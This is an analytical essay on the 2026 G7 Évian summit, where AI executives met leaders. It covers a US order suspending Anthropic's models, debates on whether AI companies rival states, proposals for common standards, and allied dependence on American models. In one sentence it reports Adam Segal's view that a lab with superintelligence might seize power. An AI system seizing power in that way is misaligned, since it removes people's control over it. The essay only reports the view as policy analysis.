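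The comparison fits less well in other respects. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board, but the forum discussed at Évian was for democracies. Such a forum could help its members share models, but China would have no reason to accept its standards, so they would hardly be global. Most members of the board also supervise important banks of their own, whereas few of the countries at the lunch had a developer of frontier models to supervise. In practice, countries without one would depend on American officials to enforce the agreed standards.

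### Mensch's objection

That dependence worried Arthur Mensch, whose company, Mistral, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. "We still need to be very wary," he told Politico after the lunch. He said a company becomes "unassailable" in other countries "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He complained that American companies tended to ask for trust, offering to set the standards at home and export them.

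A standard based on the methods of companies that already run large testing programmes would be cheap for them to meet but expensive for a smaller competitor. Hospitals and ministries in Europe might then refuse to buy any model without the approved tests. A standard that required developers to monitor users or withdraw access would also count against Mistral, even if its models were no more dangerous. Mistral publishes many of its models for anyone to download and alter, so it cannot do either in the way that Anthropic can.

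Mensch has an obvious interest, since he competes with the American companies and sells independence from them. But Lessig, who had no commercial interest, gave a similar warning in 2011 about companies that ask for regulation. The EU also had its own rules to protect. Its AI law already requires developers to evaluate and test powerful models and to inform regulators, so a standard led by Washington could compete with European law as well as with European companies.

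Other executives from outside the United States were less worried. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia, a British company, told Politico that standards would probably have the "highest impact" of the available measures and were "the most realistic to agree on". Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a Canadian company, told the Associated Press that the group had discussed a number of proposals. "I think the consensus was we need something," he said. He had advised the leaders to make sure that democracies produced the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. China held second place at the time.

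### Access to American models

Most of the other governments were more concerned with access to the models. Von der Leyen told the lunch that it was in the "mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to The National. She said that American and European financial systems were connected, so weak defences in one could presumably hurt the other. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington and said that the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

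India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, similarly told the session that all democratic countries should have access to models that can protect their critical information infrastructure, according to his office's summary in PMIndia (2026). He also asked for AI systems that are safe by design, common standards and testing frameworks, cooperation against deepfakes and online fraud, and a share of the benefits for poorer countries. Modi therefore had his own reasons for supporting the common testing that Altman had suggested.

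The leaders seem to have avoided arguing about the June order. Asked whether the talks had dealt with Anthropic's suspended models, Mensch said "it wasn't addressed head-on". The leaders had approached the subject through countries' dependence on one another's supply chains. Macron gave a stronger account when a reporter asked whether he and others had requested access. He said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to Newsday. He may have made that plea outside the lunch, or in general terms without mentioning Anthropic.

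Macron said publicly that it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". He also appealed to American self-interest, warning that the companies might lose value if Washington could cut off their customers' access at any moment. He said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

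Diplomats were discussing an arrangement called "trusted partners". Approved countries or companies would keep access to the leading American models, which G7 governments could use to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), Macron led the talks with leaders and executives on how this might work. Diplomatic sources told The National that the talks were "delicate and evolving". Trump told reporters afterwards only that his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

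The interests of the companies and the allied governments were also closest on access. Amodei wanted to regain foreign customers, and the allies wanted to be among them. The think tank Chatham House, in *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), thought that the other members would have welcomed the three chief executives' apparent support for fair access. But only the US government could grant it.

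### What the summit decided

The lunch produced no binding commitment. At his press conference that afternoon, Macron announced its main result, a promise that a number of democracies would build a platform for discussion and cooperation over the following months. They would use it to set common standards for frontier models and share information on cybersecurity. Ministers would meet in September to finish the work, and several leaders would join them. Macron wanted better regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian governments and people who might use them for attacks.

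Macron said the leaders had "agreed upon" the platform, and Lehane had noticed a "coalescing" around a similar idea. Trump sounded less committed, and did not mention a platform or standards in the remarks that Axios and Politico quoted. He called the meeting "excellent" and predicted that AI would be "the biggest thing ever". He added that it could be good or bad and needed care, but that the United States was leading China.

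The leaders adopted nine joint statements at Évian, and none of them was about AI as such. Macron listed their subjects:

- geopolitical issues
- cancer
- the Ebola outbreak
- international partnerships
- critical materials
- economic growth
- migrant smuggling
- drug trafficking
- the online safety of minors

The statement on minors dealt most directly with the companies' business. The leaders wrote that digital services had "an important role and opportunity" to be safe by design and to protect children's privacy by default, and that recommendation systems should favour material suitable for a child's age. Chatham House described most of what the leaders asked of the industry as voluntary.

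A few other passages mention AI. The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. Bitter quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithms. He also quotes a request that the G7's cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks, share information in light of recent developments in frontier models. These are small instructions to existing officials, with no rules for companies that develop frontier models and no promise of access to anyone.

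By Bitter's count, digital commitments made up 47% of the commitments in the leaders' declarations at the 2025 summit in Canada, and their share fell at Évian. Bitter thinks the substance more than made up for the smaller quantity. That seems generous, because the most substantial items he describes, the access arrangement and the American-led coalition, were still only reported plans.

Chatham House has a convincing explanation for why such a grand setting produced such a thin text. French officials designed the agenda to avoid subjects that Trump would not engage on, or on which he would take a position the others could not accept. Broad governance of digital technology was one of them. The leaders could discuss AI with the companies, but a declaration would have needed American consent. If that is right, the main obstacle to stronger rules at Évian was the US government rather than the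 companies.

The companies at the lunch probably had little influence over the texts, which officials had been negotiating for months. They seem to have had more influence over Macron's platform, which closely resembled what Altman and Hassabis requested at the lunch. Macron announced it within about an hour of the scheduled close. But he, von der Leyen and Modi all had their own reasons for wanting common standards, and the G7 already had its Hiroshima code of conduct. The executives may have helped to form an agreement that was already likely.

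### Altman's one-to-one meetings

Axios reported that Altman also held bilateral meetings with "many of the heads of state" and heard repeatedly that their countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. The reported meetings are an important part of the case for parity, because governments normally do business with one another at summits through bilateral meetings, but the evidence for Altman's is thin.

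Axios did not say how many leaders it meant by "many", and the only one it linked to Altman by name was Macron. Politico, Semafor and the Associated Press named no others. Axios also did not say who told it about these conversations, though OpenAI seems the most likely source, since its officials were briefing reporters that day. Altman may well have seen half a dozen leaders. Short talks at summits often go unannounced, and a government worried about dependence on American companies might prefer not to publicize one.

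Altman's meeting with Macron is better documented. Bloomberg reported on 17 June that Macron planned to meet executives from OpenAI and Meta, and Axios described the resulting photographs. Bloomberg also reported that Macron intended to push for European access to the leading models and had already discussed options with Amodei. He probably raised this with Altman too, but no confirmed account of their discussion exists.

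No record has come to light of a separate meeting at Évian between Altman and Modi, the other leader he might have been expected to meet. Modi's office did publish his remarks at the lunch, which it called an "Outreach Session", the usual name for the part of a summit open to guests.

Altman, Amodei and Alexandr Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, sitting in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit. The National reported that several of the 12 technology leaders had bilateral meetings with Macron. Wang was Meta's chief AI officer, not its chief executive. It therefore seems more likely that Macron was offering the same courtesy to all the companies whose models or investment he wanted than that he was treating the executives as equals of heads of state.

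### How unusual the meetings were

Heads of government had been meeting Altman for three years by then. In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he toured several continents and met leaders including Macron, Modi, the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. In London he, Amodei and Hassabis met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as a group, three years before all three were at Évian.

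Much of those conversations concerned regulation. The EU was still writing its AI law, and Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days. The leaders were meeting the head of a suddenly famous company whose product they might want to restrict, much as Sarkozy had met with Facebook and Google.

By 2025 OpenAI was also making agreements with governments. In May it started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help states build data centres and use ChatGPT in public services, and announced a very large data centre project in Abu Dhabi. In July it signed a memorandum with the British government on using AI in public services and investing in infrastructure. In October Altman met South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, to discuss cooperation on AI. The leaders of Britain and South Korea both attended the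 Évian summit, so Altman had existing business to discuss with at least two of the people there.

Before the G7 summit, the Indian news channel Republic World had already used the diplomatic term "bilateral meeting" for talks between Altman and Modi, in *PM Modi Holds Bilateral Meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The two met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during India's own AI summit, just after Modi had seen the head of the American chip company Qualcomm at the same venue. After meeting Altman, Modi wrote to him that India invited the world "to invest in our talented youth" (PMIndia, 2026), which a prime minister might say to the head of any large foreign company.

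Évian differed from these occasions mainly in its setting. In 2023 and in New Delhi, leaders received Altman as a visitor to their own countries, as they regularly receive car makers and bankers. At Évian he could see several leaders in one place, when they had limited time even for each other. The subject had also changed, since European leaders were deciding in 2023 what limits to put on OpenAI's products, and by June 2026 they were also asking how to keep access to them.

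## The claim that AI companies now rank with states

Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, claimed on 20 June, three days after the lunch, that AI companies now rank with states. He cited the executives' places among the leaders at Évian, their photographs with Macron beside the French flag, and Altman's bilateral meetings. He concluded in Axios that the companies had become the equivalent of nation-states because they were "creating the world's future economy and security infrastructure". He expected heads of state and technology executives to constantly discuss, and sometimes fight over, who controls AI, and he called Trump's dispute with Anthropic a "small test run".

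Allen infers how powerful the companies are from how the leaders treated their executives. For that to follow, he would need to show that leaders treat people this way only when they have to. Other commentators came closer to arguing this.

### Why the leaders might have needed the companies

Traders Union's *G7 summit brings AI chiefs into policy talks on sovereignty and security* reports that Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the executives' presence showed that governments now need the cooperation, and perhaps even the endorsement, of the companies building AI. Governments also need banks to cooperate against money laundering and drug companies to cooperate in a pandemic, but nobody regards those companies as states. Needing a company's endorsement before acting would be much closer to parity, but the June order shows that Washington did not need Anthropic's.

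Behram compared the executives with another summit guest, the United Arab Emirates. The country had just left OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, after 59 years, and could now pump as much oil as it liked. The G7 countries needed Gulf energy and money as well as the companies' AI models. Behram therefore described the G7 as "increasingly organized around power it does not formally hold", and said it was becoming less an exclusive club and more a place that brings powerful outsiders together.

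Behram's phrase describes the guest list well, but the situation isn't very new. The first summit, in 1975, followed an oil crisis that the members could not end by themselves. The phrase also fits the United States poorly, because the US government had just shown that it could take a company's best models off the market.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Barack Obama, went further than Behram in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026). He described the lunch as a meeting between "the sovereigns of geography" and "the sovereigns of intelligence". In his view, a handful of companies now control thinking capacity that governments, businesses and citizens depend on. He thought the executives had acted rather like sovereigns by proposing a system of oversight shared with governments.

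Two of the quotations Wheeler uses don't support his argument very well. He thought Altman sounded like someone "prepared to govern if the nations do not", but Altman had told the leaders to keep their responsibilities. Wheeler also took Amodei's warning against splintering as a plea for uniform regulation, but according to Allen, Amodei was asking democracies to stay united. Wheeler is more convincing about the companies' commercial motive. A company that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one set of rules than dozens, and American companies already complain about conflicting state laws.

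Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, agreed that the leaders had treated the executives as peers. In The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), he added that the executives were there only because the leaders had invited them, and worried that "the invitation could one day run the other way". Mukunda argued that power is zero-sum, so if executives can sit as equals at the G7, the people who represent everyone else must have less. But there were more than two sides at Évian, and Macron may well have gained some influence over Trump by having Amodei there, because he and Amodei both wanted Washington to let foreigners use Anthropic's models.

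### Bremmer's "technopolar" world

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that a few technology companies now rivalled states for geopolitical influence. Political scientists call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on how many countries dominate it, and Bremmer called the new order "technopolar".

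*Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer's own summary of the essay, began with the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. While Congress and the courts could do little, Facebook and Twitter removed Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer argued that the companies could do this because they were sovereign in digital space, where they had written the rules. Earlier powerful companies had worked through governments that were at least nominally in charge.

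He divided the companies into globalists, which want states to leave them alone; nationalists, which serve their home state; and techno-utopians, whose founders hope to replace states. Altman's speech at Évian was mostly nationalist, since he promised to obey American law, but he also expressed a globalist wish that "everyone on Earth" should benefit.

Bremmer also conceded that companies exist because states' laws create them, and that their servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory. So governments had ways to restrain the companies if they were willing to do so.

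His critics thought this concession mattered more than the rest of the argument. Joel Mathis pointed out in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* that governments can break up technology companies but not the reverse, and that Zuckerberg was unlikely to build roads, pay pensions or raise an army. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, a reply written in about late 2022, that people underestimate "the structural dependence of capital on the state". China's government had taken firm control of its technology companies, and the US Commerce Department had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China, although this hurt American companies.

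Later events weakened some of Drezner's other examples. He cited Meta's collapsing share price, but the price later recovered, and Meta was represented at Évian. He thought states were constraining Elon Musk, who then spent nearly $300 million helping Trump and other Republicans win the 2024 election and received great influence over the federal government in return. But Drezner's Commerce Department example has held up very well, since the same department sent Anthropic the letter of 12 June.

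In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) substantially changed his argument. He wrote that the state had won completely in China, and that technology leaders in the United States, with Musk as the main example, had stopped trying to escape the state and were trying to take it over. Most other countries, he argued, would have to align with one model or the other.

Bremmer warned that the alliance between Trump and the technology leaders might not last, and within a month Musk had left the government and quarrelled publicly with Trump. Bremmer also thought in his revision that foreign governments were increasingly reluctant to act against American technology companies because they feared Washington's reaction, and this view has held up better. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

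The revised argument explains the Évian summit better than Allen's does. If American companies are strong abroad partly because their government backs them, they are not acting as independent powers, and a company that falls out with Washington may lose much of that strength. Anthropic was at odds with Washington when Amodei attended the lunch.

### Companies that did rule territory

Bremmer and Mukunda both mention the English East India Company, a historical example of a company with the powers of a state. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call such enterprises company-states. These were trading firms run for profit, but their founding charters gave them sovereign powers to wage war, make peace and rule.

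The East India Company acquired these powers gradually. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces the process through the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors, managers and shareholders. Its founding charter let it make laws and punish offenders. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. It received Bombay in 1669 and could mint money by 1677. After conquering Bengal, it won the right to collect taxes there in 1765. By 1800 it ruled a fifth of the world. Mukunda puts its army at about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's.

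Mukunda admits that no AI company has a large army, but he points out that OpenAI works with the defence company Anduril to counter enemy drones and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The historian William Dalrymple, whose argument Common Dreams reported, noted that the US Army had made OpenAI's chief product officer a lieutenant colonel in a new reserve unit in June 2025. Dalrymple thought this position inside the government gave technology executives one advantage over their eighteenth-century counterparts. The appointment seems at least as likely to show the opposite, because a reserve officer takes orders from the army, whereas the East India Company's soldiers swore their oath to the company.

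The comparison is closer when it comes to buying political influence. Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the Company's stock or drew its pay in the 1770s. He compares this with a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. Yet the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda replies that politicians everywhere now know how much opposing the industry could hurt them. That is reasonable, but a company can frighten politicians with money without resembling a state.

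Britain eventually brought the East India Company under control. The Company's directors had come to regard their authority as their own right, not as something lent by the Crown and Parliament, and this claim helped provoke Parliament. Parliament rescued the Company from a financial crisis in 1773 and increased its oversight in return. The British government took over the administration of India in 1858. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", but Britain took 85 years from that first rescue to do it. Even before the rescue, the famine of 1769 and 1770 had killed at least a million people in Bengal, and the Company had raised taxes during it.

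The Company ruled Bengal while remaining subject to the government in London. An AI company could likewise be weak against one government and strong against others, so it matters which nation-states Allen had in mind.

It also matters whether he used "equivalent" to mean that the companies have the legal status of states, receive the diplomatic treatment that states give one another, or can make governments do things.

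### Legal status

Nobody in this debate thinks that OpenAI is legally a state. The usual definition of a state comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), which lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the "capacity to enter into relations with the other states". By 2016, only 16 countries had ratified the convention, all in the Americas, and the United States was the only G7 member among them. But according to *International Legal Persons*, lawyers commonly regard the definition as customary international law, so it applies well beyond those 16 countries.

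AI companies have employees and customers instead of a population, and their data centres stand on land that states govern. They come closest to meeting the last condition, since OpenAI has signed a memorandum with the British government and makes agreements with other governments. But governments also sign agreements with builders and arms manufacturers, and these are not treaties.

A state's legal rights do not depend on its power. Under the convention, states are "juridically equal" and none may intervene in another's affairs. Kenya, whose president was at the lunch, has a far smaller role in AI than Anthropic. But Lutnick could claim legal authority to tell Anthropic whom it could serve, while he had no authority to give Kenya's government any order.

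Governments can give some of the privileges of a state to a body that does not meet the definition of one. The Sovereign Military Order of Malta, a Catholic order without a country, has diplomatic relations with 115 states. Governments could presumably do something similar for an AI company, but none appears to have done so.

### Diplomatic treatment

Allen's evidence is much stronger if he meant only that leaders had started to treat the executives as they treat one another. An early sign of this came in 2017, when Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry because it thought the large companies affected Danes as much as many countries did. At Évian, Macron gave the executives several of the courtesies a visiting president would expect.

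The guest list was a poor measure of power in AI. Founders of small companies such as Black Forest Labs and Domyn sat at the same table as Altman. Published accounts mention no one from Microsoft or from Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the other companies depend on. There were no Chinese companies, although they were the American companies' closest competitors. A host can be courteous for many reasons, and Macron had chosen guests who suited his purposes, which included showing that France and its partners had AI companies of their own.

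The executives' need for an invitation does not show that they ranked below heads of state, because Modi, the prime minister of India, needed one too. A stronger argument against equal rank is that Modi's standing did not come from the invitation. If a future host leaves India out, its prime minister will still meet most of the same leaders at the G20 and the United Nations. The internet executives who met the G8 leaders in 2011 had no comparable forum, and they were not at the next summit.

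### The power to make the other side act

The June order is the best available test of whether a leading AI company can resist a government. Anthropic objected and had a plausible legal case, but it obeyed the same night.

States can retaliate when another state tries to restrict them. When Washington limited exports of advanced chips, China "retaliated with restrictions of its own", as Bremmer recalled in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. Anthropic had nothing comparable to threaten the US government with. It could have withdrawn its older models from federal agencies, but the Pentagon was already removing them, and withdrawing them would have given the government more reasons to punish the company. At the lunch, Altman also acknowledged the government's authority over his company by promising that OpenAI would obey American law, a promise no head of state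 would make about another country's laws.

The terms on which Anthropic got its models back also support this. The company made a series of promises to officials and in return regained the right to sell products it had been selling freely on 11 June.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February. Hegseth could punish the company and replace it, but he could not make it sell Claude without restrictions. The government also seems to have wanted Mythos 5 back, since Lutnick released it to defenders of critical infrastructure before he let ordinary customers have Fable 5.

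Companies can also force governments to respond just by releasing a product. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told reporters that the release of Mythos was a turning point that pushed the Trump administration to consider tighter regulation. Few companies in any industry have this much influence. But Anthropic could not choose the government's response, which included the order that shut down its models.

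In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' programme on digital policy, makes a more careful case than Allen for taking the companies seriously as powers. He calls the leading laboratories "indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". The laboratories understand their models better than regulators do and have far more money for research. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

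The US government needs the laboratories as a group more than it needs any one of them, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon showed. As long as several companies have models of similar quality and want the government's business, Washington can punish one and buy from another. A company that got far ahead of the others would be in a much stronger position. Segal thinks a laboratory with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, might even be able to seize power. If so, it may be reasonable to fear that AI companies will rank with states in the future, even though the claim describes June 2026 badly.

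### Governments without Washington's lever

However, Anthropic's obedience to the United States shows very little about how it would deal with Germany or Kenya, because the United States is the most powerful state in the world and the company is based there.

Most of the governments at the lunch could not have done what Lutnick did. They needed Anthropic to offer its models and Washington to permit the sale. Axios wrote on the day of the lunch that American policy increasingly determined who could use the most advanced AI. When EU citizens lost access to Fable 5, the EU "steered clear of making a fuss", as Politico put it, and asked for closer cooperation instead. It would probably have complained more loudly if it had had more leverage.

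The order also undermined a common plan for managing this dependence. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, said that G7 countries had assumed they could invest in their own AI while keeping unrestricted access to American technology. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States used AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* predicted that the proposed system of trusted partners would divide the West into tiers, with Washington deciding how much access each ally deserved.

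Poorer countries were even worse off. After India's AI summit in February, the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) said small and middle powers were struggling with American and Chinese companies just to make commercial AI products available in their countries.

Some governments buy what companies sell as "sovereign" AI, such as a model or data centre set up for one country. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites a warning that these products can disguise continued dependence on American firms while letting both the seller and the government appear committed to independence.

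Governments outside the United States have some power over the companies because they control access to their own markets. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. But this power works only when a government is willing to keep a product out of its market. In June 2026 the allies wanted access to the products, and no European regulator can order an American company to supply a model that Washington has told it to withhold.

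The allies were plainly dependent, but it is less clear that they depended on the companies' own decisions. Anthropic wanted to serve them, but its government stopped it. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states turn corporate infrastructure and supply chains into weapons. The June order closely fits their account, in which what looks like a company's power over a foreign country may really be its home government's power, exercised through the company.

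Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from AI models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. Meta took a milder step against a G7 member in 2023, when it chose to block news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers.

Bremmer's main example is more serious. Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion in 2022, but he refused to extend its Starlink satellite service to occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk has since said that American sanctions also prevented him from switching on the service there, so the decision may not have been entirely his. Still, Ukraine could not carry out a wartime operation because a foreign businessman had refused, so Allen's comparison would have seemed quite accurate to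 Ukraine at the time.

Washington also harms its own interests when it uses its power in this way. Segal thinks that if the government politicises its relations with AI companies, other countries will trust American technology less and adopt it more slowly. They could turn to China instead. On the day of the lunch, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, according to Quartz (2026).

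### Wheeler's enforceable standards

Although Wheeler calls the companies sovereigns, he thinks governments can still govern them. He wants the G7 to accept the executives' proposal for common standards, but with governments and civil society helping to write them. Governments would oversee the process, and the companies would have to obey the standards.

In his Brookings essay, Wheeler also calls for standards that cover more than the testing Altman and Hassabis had in mind. The industry already writes its own technical standards, such as a protocol for connecting AI models to other software. Wheeler would add behavioural standards, which would govern how companies use their control of models and computing power. Companies might have to let other developers connect to their systems, give them access to enough computing power, and submit to audits of their conduct. This would partly answer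 Mensch's complaint that American companies would use standards to entrench themselves, because a rule that opens a company's systems to competitors is hard to use to shut them out.

Wheeler offers two models from financial regulation, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The G7 created the task force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing in 2001. He is right about that date, but wrong that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis. The central bank governors of the G10 set it up in 1974, after a West German bank failed. The committee later issued the post-crisis rules he has in mind, known as Basel III.

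The mistake matters somewhat for his argument. The Basel Committee could respond to the crisis fairly quickly because its members had worked together for decades and had already agreed on two sets of rules for how much capital banks must hold, the first of which took until 1988. A new AI forum would have no such experience, and the models it was supposed to regulate would change a great deal while the forum was getting started.

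Both bodies do show that standards without legal force can become nearly compulsory. The task force assesses countries and publishes a blacklist of the worst. Its members then tell their banks to be more careful with those countries or to avoid them, which makes it expensive to stay on the list. The Basel Committee's rules take effect when national regulators write them into their own law and enforce them against banks. But neither body has companies or civil society groups as members, so they are good precedents for the enforcement Wheeler wants but poor ones for the broad participation.

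Enforcement would also be harder for AI. A financial blacklist hurts because the United States and its allies control so much of the world's banking, and they mostly use it against weaker countries. The leading AI companies are American, so the country other members would most need to pressure is the United States. If they copied the Basel system instead, American regulators would have to enforce the rules. The Trump administration had kept its own testing system voluntary. It did compel Anthropic, but alone and on its own terms, which is very different from agreeing to enforce a standard negotiated with France and Canada.

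The EU could try to enforce such standards without Washington. Its AI law allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, and few companies would want to lose the European market. But if a company left, European banks and hospitals would lose access to its model, as they did in June.

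## The July 2026 report on private control of AI and Western alliances

Emanuele Rossi's article for the Politeia Research Foundation applied the worry about dependence to military alliances. This account is based on *AI emerges as new factor in Western alliance*, a summary of the article that the Indian news agency IANS published on 16 July 2026. IANS calls the piece a "report" in its headline and an article in the text.

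IANS repeats the claim about Altman's bilateral meetings at Évian without naming any of the leaders, but Rossi's argument does not depend on it.

### Rossi's argument

Rossi begins with a split between authority and ability. States keep their legal powers and armed forces, but they depend on "technological capabilities they often neither develop nor own". Private companies already build most Western fighter jets, but a government that orders a jet usually pays for its development and decides what it must do. The AI companies developed their models mostly with private money and for ordinary customers, so defence ministries had much less say in the design.

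Alliances make the dependence harder to manage because they have to build privately made technology into shared defences. They are already doing this with simpler products. The German Marshall Fund (2026) counted six contracts between the top five American defence technology start-ups and European governments, and eight between the top five European ones and the US government. Each group had also formed 17 partnerships with companies across the Atlantic. These ties run fairly evenly in both directions, but the start-ups are not frontier AI companies, and in frontier AI Europe has much less to offer in return.

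AI companies sell across borders, but each answers to one country's government, and control over the most advanced models "remains national and can be exercised unilaterally", as IANS puts it. The US government had just shown this with the June order. Rossi concludes that allies should worry about how predictable their access is. That seems right, because unreliable access does harm even if nobody cuts it off. A general who suspects that a system could become unavailable in a crisis has to keep an older one ready or avoid relying on the new one.

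Finally, Rossi argues that Western countries may lose their lead over China before they make military use of it. Armed forces seldom adopt anything within months. He cites a warning from the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Indian Weekender's *Five eyes warns*, they wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years".

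### Eight months or two

Rossi uses two estimates of the American lead, both from an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released some eight months earlier. CAISI also read DeepSeek's own results as suggesting that the model matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

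CAISI tested the models on nine sets of tasks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives one half when ability equals difficulty.

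On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore more than twelve times DeepSeek's, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

The gap hardly appears on some well-known tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97%, Opus 4.6 scored 92% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. DeepSeek had also chosen which results to publish, whereas CAISI had settled on its tests before it saw any scores.

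CAISI isn't neutral either, because it belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China, and a large gap makes those restrictions look effective. But it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly, so eight months seems the better estimate of general ability.

### The time it takes to use a model

Whether even eight months is enough depends on how fast armed forces can adopt AI. In 2025, for example, NATO bought the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that uses AI to help commanders analyse intelligence and plan operations. NATO said that the purchase, one of the fastest in its history, took only six months from describing what it wanted to acquiring the system, and that its operations command would begin using it within another 30 days.

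If a frontier model took the same seven months, an eight-month lead would give the alliance one month with the model in service before China had one as good. With a two-month lead, China would have an equivalent five months before NATO could use its own. At the pace of an ordinary weapons purchase, China would catch up long before delivery, whichever estimate of the gap is right. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that the expected time for major Pentagon programmes to deliver even a first usable version averaged almost 12 years.

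This arithmetic is somewhat unfair to the West because it compares when Western forces adopt a model with when a Chinese company releases one. China's armed forces also need time to adopt it. Suppose the American lead is L months, Western forces take W months to adopt a model and Chinese forces take C months. The West will have the ability in service first if W is less than L + C. With an eight-month lead, Western forces can take almost eight months longer than Chinese forces and still be first, but a two-month lead allows them less than two extra months.

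Nobody outside China seems to know the value of C. Rossi writes that Beijing is accelerating its military use of AI in logistics, decision support and autonomous systems. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* gives a more modest example, reporting that DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's efforts to modernise its medical services. The article also quotes Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, who sees the danger in models becoming "good enough". If a Chinese model can do a military job adequately, a better American model that is still waiting for approval is not much of an advantage.

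A military can also adopt a new model faster once it has the computers, security approvals and trained staff to run any model. By June, three months after ordering its staff to remove Claude, the Pentagon had made good progress in replacing it. So a country that already uses AI may be able to switch models in less time than the lead that CAISI measured. Rossi's warning applies more to allies that don't yet have the computers, approvals and staff. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, said in September that NATO and Five Eyes partners lacked the resources that the United States has, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026).

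Cyber defence is probably an exception, because an organisation can start looking for flaws in its software as soon as it gets access to a model. In that field, the allies may lose more from interrupted access than from slow procurement.

### Newer estimates of the gap

The figures Rossi used were already becoming outdated on the day IANS reported them, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

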